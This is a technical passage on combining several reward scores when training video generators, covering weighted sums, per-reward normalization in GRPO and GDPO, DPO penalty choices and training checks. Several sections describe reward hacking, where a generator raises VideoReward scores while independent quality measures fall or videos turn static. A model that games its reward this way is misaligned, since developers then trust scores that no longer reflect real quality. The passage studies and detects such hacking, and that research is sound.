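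None of these video benchmarks, including *IsoVRBench*, reports accuracy on conflicting pairs. VideoGen-RewardBench already has the labels needed to calculate it. About 53% of its pairs have a winner on visual quality, and about 74% have a winner on text alignment. If ties on the two dimensions are independent and the labels agree 58% of the time when neither is a tie, then in roughly 4,000 pairs one video wins on visual quality and the other on text alignment. That is enough to measure accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. These pairs would also weaken the generator shortcut, because a model that used a single ranking of generators for both dimensions could never get both right.

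## Combining the scores and optimizing a generator against them

Even if every score measures its own dimension, a developer still needs one ranking, because best-of-n sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning all depend on which output is better overall. Scalarization combines the scores into one number, usually by a weighted sum, and so determines which output ranks higher when the scores conflict.

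### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 for visual quality and 0.5 for text alignment. In the dog-and-fence pair, video A scores 1 higher than video B on visual quality and 0.75 lower on text alignment, so the raw sum favours A by 0.25. If we divide each difference by the standard deviation for that dimension, A leads by 0.5 on visual quality and B leads by 1.5 on text alignment, so B wins by 1.0.

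Bradley–Terry scores spread out further when the labels are easier to predict, so the wider spread of the visual scores doesn't mean that people care more about visual quality. A raw sum therefore gives extra weight to whichever dimension the model predicts best.

The choice of videos used to compute the standard deviations also matters. Liu and colleagues normalize VideoReward's scores using their validation set, whose videos come from many generators. During training, however, a generator's videos are compared only with each other. If its videos for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the normalized visual score and 0.6 on the text score, text alignment will decide most comparisons even with equal weights. Computing the standard deviations from that generator's own videos avoids this. But if its videos hardly differ on some dimension, most of the remaining spread may be noise,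 and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it.

### What a weighted sum can't select

| Rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores with comparable spreads | A big lead on one dimension can make up for a big loss on another |
| Minimum of the scores | Comparable spreads and comparable zero points | Gains count only on the worst dimension, so one noisy score can decide the result |
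| Threshold on some dimensions, weighted sum of the rest | A cutoff with a fixed meaning | Outputs just below the cutoff are treated like terrible ones |
| Weights chosen at use | Separate scores until the moment of generation | The user has to know which trade-off to ask for |

A weighted sum can never select some balanced outputs, whatever the weights. Suppose three videos score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) on visual quality and text alignment. With a weight of *w* on visual quality and 1 − *w* on text alignment, their totals are

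$$1 + 8w, \qquad 9 - 8w, \qquad 4.$$

The first two totals always average 5, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the balanced video loses even though neither of the other videos scores higher on both dimensions. As *w* passes 0.5, the choice jumps from one of those videos to the other. The minimum rule would pick the balanced video because its lowest score is 4, while the lowest score of each of the others is 1.

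If the balanced video scored (6, 6), a weighted sum would select it for any *w* between 0.375 and 0.625. The problem arises only when the balanced output lies below the straight line between the two extremes. Weights that depend on the prompt, like those from ArmoRM's gate, have the same limitation for any single prompt.

Averaging each dimension across videos can also hide a failure during training. A generator whose videos score (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally often averages 5 on both dimensions. That looks better than a generator whose videos all score (4, 4), even though every video from the first generator scores 1 on one dimension. A developer who cares about this should also track the share of videos that pass on every dimension.

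### What happens when the weights change

Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off between dimensions by changing the weights at generation time. Their generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, and at each step it predicts a velocity *v*, which sets the direction of the next change. Reward guidance adjusts that direction:

$$\tilde v = v - g\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r,$$

where *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished video), *r* is the weighted sum of the scores, ∇*r* is its gradient with respect to the half-finished video, and *g* sets the strength. The generator's own parameters stay the same, so a user can choose new weights for every video.

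The guidance came from a small, separate reward model trained on noisy videos. On difficult prompts, guidance with the motion reward alone produced better motion than the unguided generator in 74.6% of comparisons. With a reward model trained only on clean videos, the figure was 38.6%, worse than no guidance.

The table shows how often VideoReward scored the guided video above the unguided one, in percent.

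Each column is one choice of weights, in the order visual, motion, text.

| Win rate on | Text only (0, 0, 1) | Mostly text (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | Less text (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) | No text (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 60.56 | 66.50 | 68.94 | 86.43 |
| Motion quality | 46.48 | 63.73 | 67.59 | 93.23 |
| Text alignment | 70.42 | 60.86 | 53.28 | 26.65 |

This is the clearest published measurement of the trade-off in video. With no weight on text alignment, the guided video matched its prompt less well about 73% of the time. That makes sense, because a fence of the wrong colour doesn't lower the other two scores. The "mostly text" weights are the most useful in practice, since all three dimensions improved in more than 60% of comparisons.

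The table's three figures for text-only weights are exactly 43, 33 and 50 out of 71. Many results on TA-Hard, the team's set of difficult prompts, are also multiples of 1/71, so the three figures may come from different prompts than the rest of the table. The trade-off is still clear in the other three columns.

### Same labels, different penalty

Which dimension loses depends on the weights and also on the penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point. For DPO, Liu and colleagues averaged the three normalized scores, marked the video with the higher average as the winner of each pair, and trained the generator on these pairs with two versions of the penalty. A direct derivation gives *β*(1 − *t*)², which is a quarter of its full strength at *t* = 0.5 and close to zero for very noisy videos. The alternative is a constant *β*. The table shows win rates against the original generator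 on prompts from VideoGen-Eval.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning videos | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 |
| DPO, penalty that depends on noise | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 |
| DPO, constant penalty | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 |

With the same dimension weights, the constant penalty raised the text win rate by 40 points and lowered the motion win rate by 10 points. Liu and colleagues think the weaker penalty let the generator overfit at high noise levels. This is plausible because the early, high-noise steps largely determine what a scene contains.

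They call this failure reward hacking, where a generator raises its score without the improvement the score was meant to measure. The better evidence for it comes from VBench, which doesn't use VideoReward. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward rated the visual quality of the generator with the noise-dependent penalty higher 88% of the time, but VBench's quality score fell from 84.37 to 81.52. The fall in text alignment isn't good evidence of reward hacking by itself, because the text score measured it correctly.

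Even the constant-penalty result warrants some caution, because VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. It rated that generator's visual quality higher in 93% of comparisons on VBench's prompts, but VBench's own quality score fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19. VBench's score for matching the prompt rose from 78.46 to 80.26.

Human annotators also compared the constant-penalty generator with the original on VideoGen-Eval. Two judged each sample, and a third settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues report that these judgments confirm the improvement, which is stronger support than the win rates from VideoReward. The human comparison doesn't include the version that lost text alignment.

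The team also trained a generator on the text score alone. Its text win rate on VideoGen-Eval was 65.49, slightly below the 68.26 from training on all three scores, so the other two rewards did no visible harm there. On TA-Hard, which has prompts such as a lion and a zebra playing soccer, training on text alone gave 84.51, compared with 73.24 for all three scores. The gap is eight prompts out of 71, so it is only weak evidence that the conflict gets worse when the prompt is hard to satisfy.

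### Normalize first or add first?

Many recent video systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of outputs. GRPO computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

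A developer can combine several rewards by adding them and normalizing the total, or by normalizing each reward and then adding. The table applies both methods to invented scores for videos A and B and a third video.

| Video | Visual | Text | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp, blue fence | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| B: slightly blurred, red fence | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.68 |
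| C: very blurred, blue fence | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −2.04 |

A and B have the same total, so adding first gives them the same advantage, even though only B has the right fence. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners, proves more generally that GRPO treats any two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum identically. Normalizing first favours B. The text scores have a standard deviation of 0.47 and the visual scores 1.25, so a point of text counts about 2.6 times as much as a point of visual quality. That is an improvement only if the raw scales didn't already reflect what the developer wanted.

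In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue for normalizing each reward within the group before adding them, then rescaling the sums across the whole batch. Their simplest example has two outputs and two pass/fail rewards. If one output fails both tests, adding the rewards before normalizing gives the other output an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Normalizing first gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two.

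The paper also claims that its method finds a signal in a group of three outputs where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. With equal weights it doesn't, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, which leaves every advantage at zero. Normalizing the rewards before adding them doesn't create a preference between outputs that trade one reward for the other one-for-one.

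On tool-calling tasks, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.2% to 40.9% for one with 3 billion, averaged over five runs. In an outside comparison, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained code models of four sizes on seven rewards and found smaller gains. The two orders of normalization differed by at most 0.2 points on average for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. These are all language tasks, and we don't have a comparable test for video.

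### Conflicts can amplify noise

Adding first has another problem that is specific to conflicting dimensions. The variance of a total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1+r_2)=\mathrm{Var}(r_1)+\mathrm{Var}(r_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2).$$

Suppose both rewards have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.98 within a group, so each video that gains on one dimension loses almost as much on the other. Their total then has a standard deviation of only 0.2. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so a lead of 0.2, which might be entirely scoring error, trains the generator as strongly as a clear win would in another group. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason for using GDPO, which keeps small differences in the total small because its final rescaling uses the whole batch.

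But GDPO can amplify noise on a single dimension. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO effectively weights each reward by the inverse of its spread within the group, so a reward that barely varies for a given prompt gets a large weight there. If all the samples in a group show a dog jumping over an equally red fence, tiny errors in the text score become full-sized advantages.

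The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* addresses this problem by normalizing each reward separately but dividing by the largest standard deviation that any group in the batch has for that reward. Suppose the text scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for one prompt, and the largest in the batch is 0.5. A video 0.05 above its group's mean gets an advantage of 1 with ordinary normalization and 0.1 with LongCat-Video's. The difference matters more with small groups, and LongCat-Video generates only four videos per prompt. However, one group with an unusually large standard deviation can shrink the advantages for every other prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the full batch, which is less sensitive to a single group.

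*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) still computes a weighted sum of the three VideoReward scores first and then normalizes the total.

### Correlated rewards count more than their weights suggest

Normalizing makes the spreads equal, but it doesn't remove correlations. Olaleye and colleagues show that the total's covariance with reward *k* is

$$w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk},$$

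where *ρ_jk* is the correlation between rewards *j* and *k*. Suppose visual and motion quality have a correlation of 0.6, neither is correlated with text alignment, and every weight is 1. The total then has a covariance of 1.6 with each of the first two and only 1 with text alignment. Text alignment is the most likely to lose out, even though the weights are equal.

Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. It reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by almost 4%. Its accuracy on new problems was no better than GDPO's, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. In a mathematics task where the rewards for accuracy and format were nearly identical, removing their shared part gave format a negative weight, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Giving text alignment a somewhat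 larger weight by hand is a cruder correction, but it can't reverse the sign of a reward.

### When one reward holds another in check

LongCat-Video's generator was trained on four rewards, each with a weight of 1. Two came from the image scorer HPSv3, one measured motion quality, and one measured text alignment. When the team trained on HPSv3 alone, the videos became more static. HPSv3 scores frames one at a time, so it doesn't reward movement, and movement can blur a frame. Adding the motion reward counteracted this, while HPSv3 still improved the picture. The team argues that using several rewards makes reward hacking less likely because they limit each other, and supports this with example videos and curves in which the rewards rise together.

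The argument works only if some reward penalizes the shortcut. VideoReward's instructions say that a largely static video should get a low motion score, but in Li, Gao and colleagues' test on edited videos, freezing the first frame raised the average motion score. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports that when Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, was trained with VideoReward, its dynamic degree, a measure of movement, fell below the original value of 58.6. Training with the paper's own reward model raised it to 70.8. The motion reward may have worked better for LongCat-Video because its team had retrained the motion model on its own labels and on grayscale video.

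Newer systems often reward the amount of movement separately. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses six rewards, including separate ones for dynamic degree and coherent motion, because overall scores had not penalized static videos effectively. A generator can also hack a movement reward by shaking everything. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* defines a movement reward that rises with movement up to a chosen level and then falls back to zero.

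In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (April 2026), Xue, Fu and colleagues describe a system that rewards video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion quality and text alignment. They tuned the weights by hand because weighting text alignment too heavily made videos look less natural, while weighting motion or aesthetics too heavily weakened the match to the prompt. In human comparisons that allowed ties, reinforcement learning improved the overall result by 31%. Visual and motion quality improved a lot, but text alignment improved only a little.

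Xue and colleagues attribute the small gain in text alignment to the limited accuracy of their text reward model. An inaccurate score does limit what its weight can achieve. If a standardized score has a correlation of 0.5 with true text alignment, a video one standard deviation higher on the score is only about half a standard deviation better aligned on average. Raising the weight would also amplify the score's noise. But two of the four rewards concern aesthetics, and the team made visual quality its main goal, so the weights could also explain the small gain. Another training run with a larger text weight would help distinguish these explanations.

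### When the easy reward wins

Weights can also fail because one reward is much easier to raise than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep their answers under 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and accuracy dropped at first. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

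It worked better to set a threshold, so that the 7-billion-parameter model could earn the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the untrained model's 85.6%. With add-first GRPO, accuracy reached only 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers was 29.2%.

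The equivalent for video would be to count visual quality only when the text score is above a cutoff, so a beautiful video with a blue fence would get no reward for its visual quality. Unlike correctness in mathematics, a Bradley–Terry text score has no obvious cutoff, so the developer would have to set one using videos that people have marked as matching or not matching their prompts.

### What to watch during training

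A developer should plot every score separately, along with the amount of movement, because a rising total can hide a falling dimension. Averages can also hide problems. In the mathematics experiment, GRPO's average length reward stayed almost perfect while its longest answers grew sharply after about 400 steps, and accuracy began to fall at about the same time. For video, the equivalent check is to look at the lowest-scoring 5% of clips on each dimension.

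Some of these scores should come from a reward model that played no part in training. *Astrolabe* runs this check during training by ranking each clip with its main reward model and with several others. When the main model ranks a clip much higher than the others do, it treats the gap as a sign of reward hacking and applies its penalty selectively to such clips.

Human checks are most useful on the dimension whose score isn't rising. If the text alignment score is flat, people can tell whether the generator has stopped improving or the reward model fails to detect the improvement. A stalled generator calls for a different weight or harder prompts, while a faulty reward model calls for better text labels. Methods that adjust gradients, such as RACO, can't fix a faulty reward model because they rely on its scores. With 200 pairs of videos from the old and new generators, a win rate near 50%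 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to catch a fall like the one to 28%.

People should also check the dimensions that are rising fastest, since hacking is most likely there. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality. Long DPO training badly damaged their generator even while some dimensions improved, so they used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, for a single pass over the data.

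It's best to set the stopping rule before training starts. For example, a developer could save the generator every 50 steps, have people compare each saved version with the original on every dimension, and keep the last version before any dimension's win rate falls clearly below 50%. The total reward is often still rising at that point.
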